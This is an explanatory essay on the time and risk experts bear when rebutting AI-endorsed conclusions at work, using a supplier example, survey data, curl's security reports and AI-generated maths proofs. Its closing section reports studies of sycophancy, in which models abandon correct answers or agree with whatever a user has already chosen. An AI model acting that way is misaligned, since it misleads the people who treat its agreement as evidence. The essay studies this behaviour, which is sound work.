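# When experts must rebut conclusions backed by AI: the cost of disagreement inside organizations

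## What the burden is and why AI changes it

An AI-endorsed conclusion is a claim or recommendation that someone in an organization supports with an AI system's output. The output may be prose from a generative model such as a chatbot, or a number from an older scoring algorithm of the kind banks use to rate borrowers. When the output is wrong, someone who knows better has to show that it is. The rebuttal cost is all the time this person spends and the risk they take, from the first check to the aftermath. Much of this cost predates AI. The incremental cost is the part that would not have arisen if a colleague had made the same claim without AI.

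### A dispute over one claim in twelve

Suppose a manufacturer buys valve castings from two suppliers, and a manager wants to drop the smaller one. He asks a chatbot to assess the risk of relying on the larger supplier. Four minutes later he has a report with twelve numbered claims, a risk matrix and a recommendation to go ahead. The recommendation depends mostly on claim seven, that the supplier's second plant could take over full production within two weeks if its main plant stopped. The purchasing director will decide on Thursday. On Monday an engineer who has worked with the supplier for years reads the report and thinks claim seven is false because, as far as she knows, the second plant has no furnace that can heat-treat these castings.

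Here the manager is the proposer, the engineer is the expert, and the director is the decision-maker. One person can hold two of these roles. For example, if the director had prompted the chatbot, the engineer would have to argue against the person who decides.

To notice the error, the engineer has to read all twelve claims carefully, since she cannot know beforehand which one is wrong. Checking that claim takes longer, because she has to look for the last site audit, write to the supplier's quality manager and wait for an answer, while her own project loses those hours. Checking is slow even with good tools. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people using purpose-built software to check data-driven articles reached an average of six verdicts each in sessions of about 24 minutes. That is roughly four minutes per verdict, as long as the chatbot took to produce the whole supplier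 report.

Then she has to write the objection down for a director who is not a metallurgist. No one else has to put in much effort until she tries to persuade the director, who then has two documents to read and a disagreement to settle. The manager still has little to do if he can paste her note into the chatbot and come back with an answer.

The consequences of the disagreement are the hardest part of the burden to measure in hours. If the engineer wins, the company keeps its second supplier, but a colleague has lost an argument to her in front of the director, and few people get credit for preventing a stoppage. If she loses but was right, the company pays when the main plant stops. She may also be wrong, perhaps because the supplier installed a furnace last spring. Then the company has paid for a delay, and the director will be less willing to listen to her next time.

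### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence or lose the argument. A presumption is the conclusion that stands if nobody proves otherwise. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) defines the second in terms of the first, so that a claim is a presumption when the burden of proof rests with anyone who would reject it. The paper starts from Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop who wrote on rhetoric. Whately called a presumption a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that the claim stands until someone brings a sufficient reason against it. He insisted that calling a claim a presumption does not mean it is probable.

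Whately held that there is a presumption against changing existing arrangements. The existing arrangement here is two suppliers, so on his view the presumption should favor the engineer, and the manager, who wants the change, should have to make the case for it.

Godden and Walton distinguish between the global burden attached to a whole case and the local burden attached to a single claim, and this distinction helps show how the manager gets out of this. He still has the global burden, but he appears to have met it because the report contains twelve claims and a recommendation. The director puts it on Thursday's agenda and asks for comments by Wednesday. From then on, claim seven stands unless the engineer rebuts it, and she has only until Wednesday to do so. A chatbot's sentence about the second plant now counts as true by default, though no one decided that it should, because it was in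 a finished document when the director asked who objected.

The philosopher Alfred Sidgwick complained in 1884 that rules of this sort need an institution with the authority to frame them, and that everyday argument has none. Outside such institutions, he thought, asking people to prove what they assert amounts to asking a favour. A company falls between a court and everyday conversation. The director could make it a rule to disregard any statement about a supplier's capacity until the manager shows where it came from. Without such a rule, whoever first presents a complete document has the advantage.

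Godden and Walton write that overturning a presumption should normally take less than conclusive proof of the opposite. The engineer should therefore not have to prove that the second plant could never do the work. If she gives good grounds for doubt, the manager should have to defend the claim. Her expertise does not settle the matter, however. Whately allowed a fair presumption in favour of the most eminent people in a field, but then withdrew much of it because he thought experts are biased towards whatever sets them above the uninitiated.

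### Brandolini's law and the objection to it

In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The economist Frédéric Bastiat made the same complaint in 1845, when he wrote that his opponents could state a half-truth in a few words and that he needed long, dry dissertations to show it was incomplete.

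Brandolini's law is an adage, and its factor of ten does not come from a measurement. The article *Brandolini's Law*, in the newsletter *Effectiviology*, describes it as a general observation that is sometimes wrong. It is also subject to a selection effect, because most nonsense convinces nobody and needs no refutation. People remember the nonsense that was believed, which is likely to be the kind that takes more effort to refute. The adage is also about people who do not care whether they are right, whereas the manager in the example may care a good deal, and eleven of his twelve claims may be true.

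Elliot Temple, who calls his philosophy Critical Fallibilism, thinks the adage is backwards. He argues in *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms* that criticism is easier than proof, because a proof must deal with every possibility while a criticism only has to identify one error. An aeroplane with a thousand good features still crashes if its engine has one fatal fault. According to a summary of his essay *Brandolini's Law*, the mistake is to treat argument as a points system, in which a critic must outweigh all the points in an idea's favour. Asking "Source?" is a full reply to a bare assertion, and it takes less effort than making the assertion did.

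Some fields do work this way. Mathematicians can often dismiss a bad proof of a famous problem quickly, however long its author spent on it. The engineer has the same advantage only if claim seven is specific enough for a fact to contradict it and she has that fact available. The recommendation must also depend on the claim, or the manager can drop the claim and rely on the other eleven. Finally, the others have to accept her fact. A commenter on Temple's post pointed out that observations can be mistaken, as with the canals on Mars, and that people can adjust a theory to accommodate an objection. The manager might answer that the second plant would send its castings out for heat treatment, which gives the engineer a new claim to check. Temple concedes that clear counter-examples are not always available, and that a critic may have to do real research to expose invented sources.

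The deeper disagreement is about how much credit a claim gets before anyone supports it. Temple gives an unsupported assertion none, so asking "Source?" is enough to dismiss it. In the director's meeting, claim seven already stands unless someone rebuts it, and if the manager has no source, the director may ask the engineer for hers. Temple's reply spares the expert work only where the proposer carries the burden of proof.

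### Claims that carry their evidence

The engineer's workload also depends on what evidence the claim cites. If claim seven cites a page of the supplier's latest audit that lists the equipment at the second plant, she can open the page, look for the furnace and finish in minutes, whether or not the claim is right. If it instead reads "the supplier maintains robust redundancy across its sites", with no reference, she must first work out what would make that sentence true and then search for evidence, and finding none proves little. A citation to a nonexistent audit is worse than no citation, because she has to search for the document before she can say that it is missing.

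Research on AI advice supports the same conclusion. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI system's explanation helps a decision-maker to the extent that it lets them verify the recommendation. Its clearest example is a maze, where finding a path is slow but anyone can trace a proposed one and see whether it hits a wall. Many explanations don't allow this kind of check. A list of how heavily a scoring algorithm weighted each input may expose an absurd weight, but it usually won't show whether the score is right. The literature reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) shows that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but that they reduce this overreliance when verifying the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

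Even the order of the evidence affects how hard a claim is to check. In a small experiment in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), some readers worked down a list of sentences that a language model had ranked by usefulness, and others got a set that the model had selected. Readers of the ranked list verified claims successfully 94% of the time and read 2.48 sentences on average, compared with 74% and 3.85 sentences for readers of the selected set. So a manager can control part of the engineer's burden through how the evidence is presented.

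### What AI changes

This burden can arise without AI, as when a consultant's glossy report puts an engineer in the same position. Generative AI changes how much work it takes to produce a case, how much readers can infer from outward signs of effort, and how authoritative the source seems. These changes are easy to confuse because a chatbot's report involves all three at once.

The plainest change is that objections take less effort to produce. Phil Calçado, a software engineer, used to answer offhand objections to his designs by asking people to show their work. In *AI and Brandolini's Hell Loop*, he writes that most gave up, though occasionally someone came back with a good argument. Now they can upload a few documents to a chatbot and ask it to make their case. Sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with what the user seems to want, makes a supportive answer likely. The result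 looks sound until someone reads it closely, and if he lists the errors, they can have the chatbot respond to those too. This is one person's account, and it doesn't measure how often this happens. It does show that AI can make it easy to answer a rebuttal as well as to raise the first objection. It also shows that the roles can be reversed, with the expert making the proposal and others using AI to object.

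Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models what readers do when writing gets cheaper and their attention does not grow. His readers are scientists with a pile of papers, but a director with a full inbox has much the same choice. Let ρ be an author's reputation, meaning the probability that the author's paper is correct. Let V be the value of using a correct paper, D the damage from using an incorrect one, and c the cost of checking. The average payoffs are then:

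- ignore the paper: 0
- trust it unchecked: ρV − (1 − ρ)D
- check it, and use it only if it is correct: ρV − c

Checking is worthwhile only while the effort it takes, c, is below both ρV and (1 − ρ)D, where ρ is the author's reputation. With V = 1 and D = 2, readers check authors whose reputation is between 0.30 and 0.85 when c is 0.3, but only those between 0.60 and 0.70 when c is 0.6. Once c reaches two-thirds, they check nobody, trust every author with a reputation of two-thirds or more, and ignore the rest. Easier writing raises c because more papers compete for the same hours of readers' time.

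A manager with a good reputation would then get his report through unchecked. The director will decide whether to ignore, check or trust the engineer's rebuttal in the same way. Kuhle's result reverses if AI reduces the attention needed to check a document by a larger proportion than it reduces the effort needed to write one. That seems plausible for claims that someone can settle from files, but somebody still has to ask the plant's staff about the furnace or go and inspect it.

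Readers also lose signs of effort. A long, careful report used to take days to write, and a person who knew little about the subject would struggle to produce one. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning one that is informative because it is harder to produce for people who lack the quality it indicates. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, says that reviewers of academic papers long treated clear prose as a proxy for clear thought, which did little harm while good prose was hard to produce. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (2026) makes the more general point that a text has become weaker evidence of its producer's knowledge, effort or care.

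The best measurements come from Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), which studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where bids in the sample ran from $30 to $250. Before language models spread, tailoring an application one standard deviation more closely to the job raised a worker's chance of winning it as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After the models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailored applications, and tailoring no longer predicted success. In a simulated market with no such signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

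Those employers had at least stopped rewarding polished writing. Other readers seem slower to adjust. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite the wide use of generative AI. If the director does the same, the manager gets credit for diligence that the chatbot's report did not require. If the director has learned to discount polish, the engineer's careful memo loses value along with the chatbot's report.

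The remaining change is in authority, or who a conclusion seems to come from. Reputation can sway even trained readers. Kuhle cites an experiment in which 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it listed only its Nobel laureate co-author, and 65% when it listed only a junior co-author. A chatbot has no such reputation, but *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that the smooth explanations accompanying its answers make them more credible to users. Whether managers defer to AI is a question for experiments.

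Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. It produces errors of commission, when people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The director makes an error of commission by accepting claim seven over the engineer's memo, and an error of omission by never asking about the supplier's finances because none of the twelve claims mentions them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the bias in both older, non-AI automation in aviation and AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and adds that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

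An older scoring algorithm can have this authority without any prose. If the company's software had rated the supplier 12 out of 100 for risk, the engineer would have a number to dispute instead of claim seven, and she would need to find out what went into that number before she could begin.

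## Measuring what a rebuttal costs

Suppose the chatbot's report in the supplier dispute cites no sources, and the engineer checks all twelve claims because she can't tell which ones the director will care about. At 15 minutes each, that takes three hours. Writing her objection takes another hour. If the director then calls a half-hour meeting with her and the manager, the three of them spend a combined hour and a half there. The rebuttal takes 5.5 hours of working time in total, compared with four minutes to produce the report.

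Now suppose every claim cites a document, and the director has agreed to drop the recommendation if claim seven is false. The engineer opens the cited audit at the right page, sees no furnace on the equipment list and writes three sentences. The manager and the director read them, and the whole process takes about half an hour without a meeting.

| Work | No sources, twelve claims to check | Sources attached, claim seven decides |
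|---|---|---|
| Checking | 12 × 15 min = 3 h | 10 min |
| Writing | 1 h | 10 min |
| Meeting or reading | 3 people × 30 min = 1.5 h | 2 people × 5 min = 10 min |
| Total | 5.5 h | 0.5 h |

Disputing the report takes about 80 times as long as producing it did in one case and seven or eight times as long in the other. These ratios measure the imbalance, but not whether 5.5 hours is too much to spend. That is little time to spend checking a report if a stoppage at the main plant would idle the manufacturer for a week, but it is a lot if managers send the engineer ten such reports a month and nine of them are right.

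### What to log

Few direct measurements exist of experts rebutting AI-endorsed conclusions inside firms, so an organization that wants numbers will probably have to collect its own. A shared spreadsheet with an entry for each disputed document is enough. Everyone who works on the dispute adds their minutes the same day, since few people remember accurately how they spent last month. Recording checking, writing, meetings and follow-up separately helps because each calls for a different remedy. Attaching sources, for example, shortens the checking but does little about a meeting that the director would have called anyway.

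Meeting time is easy to undercount. A one-hour meeting of six people takes six hours of staff time, plus preparation time. If the dispute took up a third of the agenda, a third of that total belongs in the log. The log should also include time spent by people who didn't attend, such as a colleague who searched the archive for the old audit. Waiting time needs a separate column, because writing to the supplier's quality manager takes ten minutes of work, but his answer may take three days and arrive after the decision.

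The log should also cover cases where the engineer didn't object. If she checks a claim and finds that it is right, she should still record the time she spent. If she suspects an error but decides that objecting isn't worth it, she should note that in a line. Otherwise an office where people have given up objecting will look like one where objecting takes no time. The risk to her standing can't be measured in minutes, so a sentence about what happened afterwards is more useful than a made-up number.

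This total includes time the engineer would have spent anyway, since he would also have had to dispute claim seven if the manager had written it himself. The practical way to estimate how much time AI added is to log the hours spent disputing similar documents that people wrote without AI, and subtract them from the total. Suppose the manager's own memo would have contained four claims. If checking them takes one hour, and the writing and the meeting take as long as before, the total is 3.5 hours, which means AI added two hours.

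That subtraction leaves out documents that nobody would have written without AI. Say that before AI, experts disputed n₀ documents a month at an average of h₀ hours each, and that they now dispute n₁ documents at h₁ hours each. The rise in monthly hours is:

n₁h₁ − n₀h₀ = n₀(h₁ − h₀) + (n₁ − n₀)h₁

The term n₀(h₁ − h₀) is the extra time spent on disputes that would have happened anyway, and (n₁ − n₀)h₁ is the time spent on additional disputes. In an invented example, a company that had four disputes a month of 3.5 hours each now has ten of 5.5 hours each, so its monthly total rises from 14 hours to 55. Of the extra 41 hours, 8 come from longer disputes and 33 from additional ones. A company that compared only the hours per dispute would miss most of a change like this.

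### The workslop survey

The best-known figures on this sort of burden come from a survey about "workslop", AI-made work that looks finished but lacks substance. BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, ran the online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers with Stanford University's Social Media Lab in August and September 2025. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and that each incident took 1 hour 56 minutes of their time. *How 'workslop' is wasting workers' time and creating AI resentment* (MacLellan, 2025) gives examples of the extra work, such as redoing a report or holding a meeting about a confusing memo.

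BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, and at $9 million a year for an organization of 10,000 people. The larger figure follows from the smaller one:

10,000 employees × 40% affected × $186 × 12 months = $8,928,000

BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* lists the $186 simply as a monthly cost per employee, so a reader could easily multiply it by the whole workforce instead of 40% of it and get $22 million. The $186 probably also covers more than one incident a month, since a single incident at that cost would value the employee's time at $96 an hour.

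BetterUp's $9 million estimate includes time that people would have spent even if the sender hadn't used AI. Alex Liebscher, a research scientist there, later told the journalist Katie Jacobs that AI use adds about 20 minutes to each instance. By that estimate, comparable work made without AI would have taken about an hour and 36 minutes to deal with, instead of an hour and 56 minutes. The extra 20 minutes is 17% of the total time, and 17% of $8.9 million is about $1.5 million. BetterUp calls its $9 million a floor because it leaves out staff turnover and damaged relationships, but the figure is nearly six times too high as an estimate of the working time that AI added.

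The 20 minutes applies only where the sender would have sent something anyway. If AI led people to send memos they would otherwise never have written, the full 1 hour 56 minutes counts for each of those memos. The published figures don't separate them from the rest.

Respondents estimated all these numbers themselves and decided what counted as workslop, and someone who resented a memo may overestimate the time they spent on it. BetterUp also has a commercial interest, since its summary of the findings ends by recommending its own platform. Workslop is also only loosely comparable to a wrong AI-endorsed conclusion. People can often redo or ignore an empty memo, but rebutting a specific false claim that a director is about to act on requires evidence and an argument, which may well take longer.

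The survey is more useful on where this work comes from. Coworkers sent 40% of it, while 18% went from staff to managers and 16% from managers to staff, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. Staff who want to dispute work in that last group have to object to a manager. After receiving such work, 42% of respondents trusted the sender less. The engineer instead worries about what the manager will think of her for objecting.

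### Security reports at curl

Checking is easier to observe where people do it in public. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw in it. The reporter is the proposer, and a small security team is both the expert and the decision-maker. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, has written about this work since before AI-written reports began arriving.

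In December 2023 the team received a neatly written report of a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg describes reading the code three times in nineteen minutes before he asked the reporter where the overflow was. The reporter's replies contained repeated fabrications and showed several signs of having been written by a language model. Stenberg closed the case that afternoon because there was no overflow. He had dismissed an earlier report, whose sender admitted to using Google's chatbot, with much less effort. He concluded that worthless reports take longer to reject when they look more credible.

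By July 2025, about a fifth of submissions were what Stenberg called AI slop. About 5% of the year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, down from more than 15% in earlier years. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he estimates that each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. With one genuine vulnerability in twenty reports, the team would have spent 30 to 240 person-hours for each one it found. Some of his colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

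The reports have since become much better. In *ignore the slop* (October 2026), Stenberg says that invented reports have practically disappeared since spring. He no longer calls AI-written reports slop, because they are typically correct, though far too long. Many include a reproducer, which is code that triggers the problem. Preparing one used to be a hard part of a reporter's work, but now it takes a prompt or two.

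The team's workload still grew. In late May it was getting more than one report a day, at least four times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). His weekly log of October 24, 2026, records that about ten arrived each day for a while and that he spent most of that week sorting them. Even at the lowest estimate from 2025, ten reports a day would take 15 person-hours. In the slides for his October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he put the work at hours to days per issue and noted that better reports take more time.

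In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report proposed a patch that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. So 41 reports identified a real problem, but 36 of them wrongly called it a vulnerability, partly because the team had recently raised its threshold for what counts as one. Because these problems are real, reviewers can't dismiss such reports as made up. They have to work out whether each defect could harm a user, which requires knowing how people use the software.

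If the same happens in companies, experts will meet fewer false claims as AI improves, but the disputes that remain will take longer. The engineer might find that the second plant does have a furnace, but that it is too small to take over full production. A log therefore needs more outcomes than "right" and "wrong". The labels curl uses, which Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), are a usable model. A suspected vulnerability is labeled ASSESS until someone judges it. It then gets NONE if it is only a bug, or a severity such as LOW. The team will reconsider a NONE if anyone brings a convincing argument. A company could mark a claim as open, wrong, overstated or right. It should also log the hours spent fixing a real problem separately, because they are not time spent disputing a claim.

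In late October curl began handling all but the most serious vulnerability reports in public. Stenberg says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this won't reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share the work. A company could detect such a change in its log only if the log recorded hours by person.

His October slides also quote a much larger imbalance from the vendor Contrast Security. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, and reviewing them cost $128,000 in engineers' time. That total assumes a flat half hour per finding, or 1,780 hours, so it is closer to the twelve-claim arithmetic than to a timed measurement. Curl's security team has the final say on its own verdicts, so none of the curl figures include the time an expert in a company may spend persuading a superior.

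### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, but someone still has to judge whether the formal statement it verified is the one mathematicians were asking about. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that no machine can settle this alone. Before a machine could compare the formal statement with the informal question, someone would have to write the question in formal terms, and a person would then have to judge that translation.

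They compare two releases from OpenAI. In May 2026 one of its models disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, and five mathematicians published a readable, human-checked version of the argument the same day. In August the company released ten results with Lean proofs, including a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns whether certain groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. A critique that looked machine-written appeared within a day. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and others found an apparent error in it. Four weeks later the dispute was unresolved, and some participants had asked language models which side was right.

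The obstacle was checking definitions, not the amount of reading. A person had to read only 55.6 kilobytes of statements, compared with 20.6 megabytes of Lean proofs, a ratio of 1 to 379. The disputed statement was 223 lines long, which Kallel and El Louadi call an afternoon's work for the right reader. But the twelve statement files contained 218 definitions of their own, and a reader has to compare each with its standard meaning instead of relying on Lean's shared library. For the disputed result, that takes a specialist in the relevant algebras who also reads Lean fluently and is willing to spend days on another organization's claim.

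This kind of shortage would not show up in a log that totals hours without recording who spent them. Kallel and El Louadi express it as two rates. If it costs g to generate a claim, a budget B pays for B/g claims. If a competent audit takes a hours, experts with H hours available can audit H/a claims. OpenAI reported a computing cost below $2,000 per problem, so g is small and falling. In the supplier example, each twelve-claim report takes 4.5 hours of the engineer's time. If she can spare nine hours a week, she can dispute two reports in that week, however many the managers produce.

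Two cases from one laboratory are weak evidence for a general rule, and Kallel and El Louadi concede that file size is a crude measure of reading effort. Their philosophical argument doesn't fully support their conclusion either, because even if a person must make the final judgment about what a statement means, that judgment need not always take as long. A model that read the paper and the Lean code side by side could point the specialist to the few definitions that look odd, which would lower *a*.

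OpenAI's next release, on October 6, was far larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. Pointing out the error was a decisive criticism in Elliot Temple's sense, because it was reason enough to withdraw all three manuscripts without weighing their other merits.

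The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code. About 45% of the manuscripts did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language. Readers still have to check what the code proves. For around 38 of 290 theorems, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, according to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mastodon. For example, the code for the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, proves a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but someone who assumed that attached code always covers the main result would be wrong for roughly one theorem in eight. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion", as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

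Kallel and El Louadi would like laboratories to publish how many problems they attempted and abandoned, how many hours people spent reviewing the statements, and who the reviewers were and what qualifications they had. A company's log could include much of the same information, such as how many versions of the supplier report the manager discarded before he circulated one, and whether anyone who knew about castings had read it. The organization's rules on evidence should determine whether he has to attach that information.

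### Where AI makes checking cheaper

AI also reduces the work of checking, most clearly where a machine can run the test. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes how AI lets mathematicians formally verify their own papers, and links to instructions that any of them can follow with a subscription to a leading model. By May 2026, AI tools that scan curl's code had led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months. Other AI tools comment on proposed changes before the maintainers accept them. Stenberg says these tools regularly catch mistakes, though people still review the changes.

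The curl project used to have much less trouble with proposed code changes than with security reports, because about 200 automated tests ran before a person had to look at a change. By October 2026, the number of proposals made with AI had risen steeply, their quality was uneven, and the project limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time. Tests can reject code that doesn't work, but a maintainer still has to understand the code that passes.

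An AI system with access to the manufacturer's files could find the supplier's old audits and compare the equipment lists for the engineer. If each check took four minutes, as each verdict did in the FYI study, her twelve checks would take 48 minutes instead of three hours, and the whole dispute would take 3.3 hours instead of 5.5. Even if the checks took no time, the writing and the meeting would still take 2.5 hours. The company saves more time if the manager runs the same checks before circulating the report, because he can then delete a false claim before anyone has to write an objection or attend a meeting.

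## Finding out who is right when expert and AI disagree

Whether 5.5 hours is too much to spend on the supplier dispute depends partly on how often objections like the engineer's are right. If experts who dispute AI-endorsed conclusions are mostly wrong, a time-consuming rebuttal process keeps them from replacing good answers with bad ones, but if they are right often enough, it leaves in place errors that would have been worth the time to correct. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) point out in *The Value of AI Advice* that AI advice can improve an expert's judgment only when it contradicts that judgment. Experts then need time to reconcile the two, and the organization has to weigh that time against the gain.

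### When a review is worth the hours

Suppose an AI system and an expert answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The AI gets 50 wrong and the expert gets 100 wrong, but never the same ones. They therefore disagree 150 times, and the expert is right in 50 of those cases. If a review takes two hours and always finds the correct answer, the company can choose between these policies:

| Policy | Errors left | Review hours |
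|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 50 | 0 |
| Always follow the expert | 100 | 0 |
| Review every disagreement | 0 | 300 |

Reviewing takes 300 hours and removes the 50 errors that the AI alone would have left, so each error caught takes six hours. That is worthwhile if an uncorrected error would cost the company more than the value of six hours of work. A wrong date on an internal slide probably wouldn't, but an error that stopped a factory for a week would cost far more. The company also shouldn't simply let the expert win, because the table shows that the number of errors would double from 50 to 100 if the director gave way every time.

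In general, let c be the cost of a review, p the share of disagreements in which the expert is right, and L the loss from an uncorrected AI error. A review saves pL on average, so it is worthwhile when

pL > c, or L > c/p

With c at two hours and p at one third, L has to exceed six hours.

Real reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they accept a share r of the expert's correct objections and a share w of her mistaken ones, and that wrongly overturning the AI also costs L. The condition becomes

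[pr − (1 − p)w] × L > c

If reviewers accept 90% of correct objections and 10% of mistaken ones, L has to exceed about 8.6 hours. If they accept half of the mistaken ones, the bracketed term is negative, and reviews do harm however high the stakes, because the reviewers don't separate correct objections from mistaken ones well enough.

Experts and AI systems also make some of the same mistakes. If the AI makes a errors, the expert makes e, and k of them are shared, then

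p = (a − k) / (a + e − 2k)

With 30 shared errors in the example, there are 90 disagreements and the expert is right in 20 of them, or 22%. Catching each error then takes nine hours. Nobody disputes the 30 shared errors, so reviewing disagreements will never find them.

### Why experts stay silent too often

These calculations treat the company as one party that pays for reviews and benefits from them. In practice the expert may do most of the work while the company gets most of the benefit. Say an uncorrected error would cost the company 40 hours. A two-hour review is then worthwhile whenever the expert has more than a 5% chance of being right. She has to fit those two hours around her own work, however. Suppose that winning the dispute is worth five hours of work to her in credit, and that losing it costs her the equivalent of three hours in standing. If q is her chance of being right,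 she gains from objecting only when

5q − 3(1 − q) > 2

This means q has to exceed 62.5% before she objects. When q is between 5% and 62.5%, she stays silent even though the company would gain from her objection. If she thinks she has a one-in-three chance of being right in each of the 150 disagreements, she never objects, and the company saves 300 hours of reviews but loses 2,000 hours to errors.

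Her silence would be right if an error lost the company only four hours, because a review would then be worthwhile only if the chance of an error were above 50%. But what she personally stands to lose by objecting doesn't shrink when the company has more at stake, so it deters her from raising important objections as well as trivial ones.

Some evidence from American courts suggests that private stakes affect whether people follow a recommendation. Bail judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, often with a recommendation from an older scoring algorithm. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes.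 Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The number of defendants who missed court or were arrested again changed little, so the judges' decisions did not become noticeably better.

### What an AI endorsement is worth as evidence

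A manager who says that the chatbot agrees with him is offering its agreement as evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely the chatbot was to agree if he was wrong. The standard measure is a ratio:

chance of endorsement if the claim is true ÷ chance of endorsement if the claim is false

Multiplying the earlier odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the new odds. If the director thought claim seven was as likely true as false, a ratio of 9 raises her odds to nine to one, or a 90% probability. A ratio of 1 leaves her at 50%.

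Suppose that a chatbot endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones when a manager asks neutrally. The ratio is 9. Now he states his own view first, and the chatbot gives way in a share s of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. The ratio falls to

(0.9 + 0.1s) / (0.1 + 0.9s)

which approaches 1 as s approaches 1.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured something close to s. They gave models factual multiple-choice questions along with a user's suggestion that conflicted with the model's own answer. Half of the suggestions were correct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Putting those rates into the formula gives:

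| How often the model gives way | True claims endorsed | False claims endorsed | Ratio | Chance the claim is true, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 21% (Opus 5) | 92% | 29% | 3.2 | 76% |
| 78% (Sonnet 5) | 98% | 80% | 1.2 | 55% |

The 90% and 10% are invented, and the calculation assumes that a model gives way equally often to true and false suggestions. That assumption may be slightly too pessimistic, because *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models give way more readily when their original answer was wrong, which would make an endorsement slightly stronger evidence. But a model's confidence in a correct answer may do little to stop it from giving way when a manager argues back. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that most models with assistant training give up high-confidence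 answers as often as low-confidence ones when a user objects and names an alternative.

A more stubborn model can also reject correct suggestions. When a suggestion came from a credible source instead of the user, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, and in half of those cases the suggestion was right. Instructions against sycophancy also made models less willing to accept good corrections. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is part of a more general tendency to update on whatever the prompt contains. For most models, a user's report that a lookup tool had returned an answer had nearly as much influence as the tool itself. A manager who types "our auditors have confirmed the second plant's capacity" may therefore get the model's endorsement without providing the audit.

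The wording of a question also affects how often a model agrees. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, put 20 personal decisions to 106 models, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. Stating a choice ("I've settled on Luna") before asking whether it was the better one raised agreement by 24 points on average, and raised it in 105 of the models. Parikh tested both options in each decision, so the increase went to whichever one the user had named. These questions have no correct answer, but a similar increase on factual questions would make a model's agreement weaker evidence. If a model endorses 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, it is three times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. Adding 24 points to both rates lowers that ratio to 1.9.

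Some newer models resist the most obvious kind of leading question. Compared with a neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when the user ended with "right?" but 14 points more often when the user ended with "maybe?". A company that tested its chatbot only with "right?" could wrongly conclude that leading questions no longer affected its answers.

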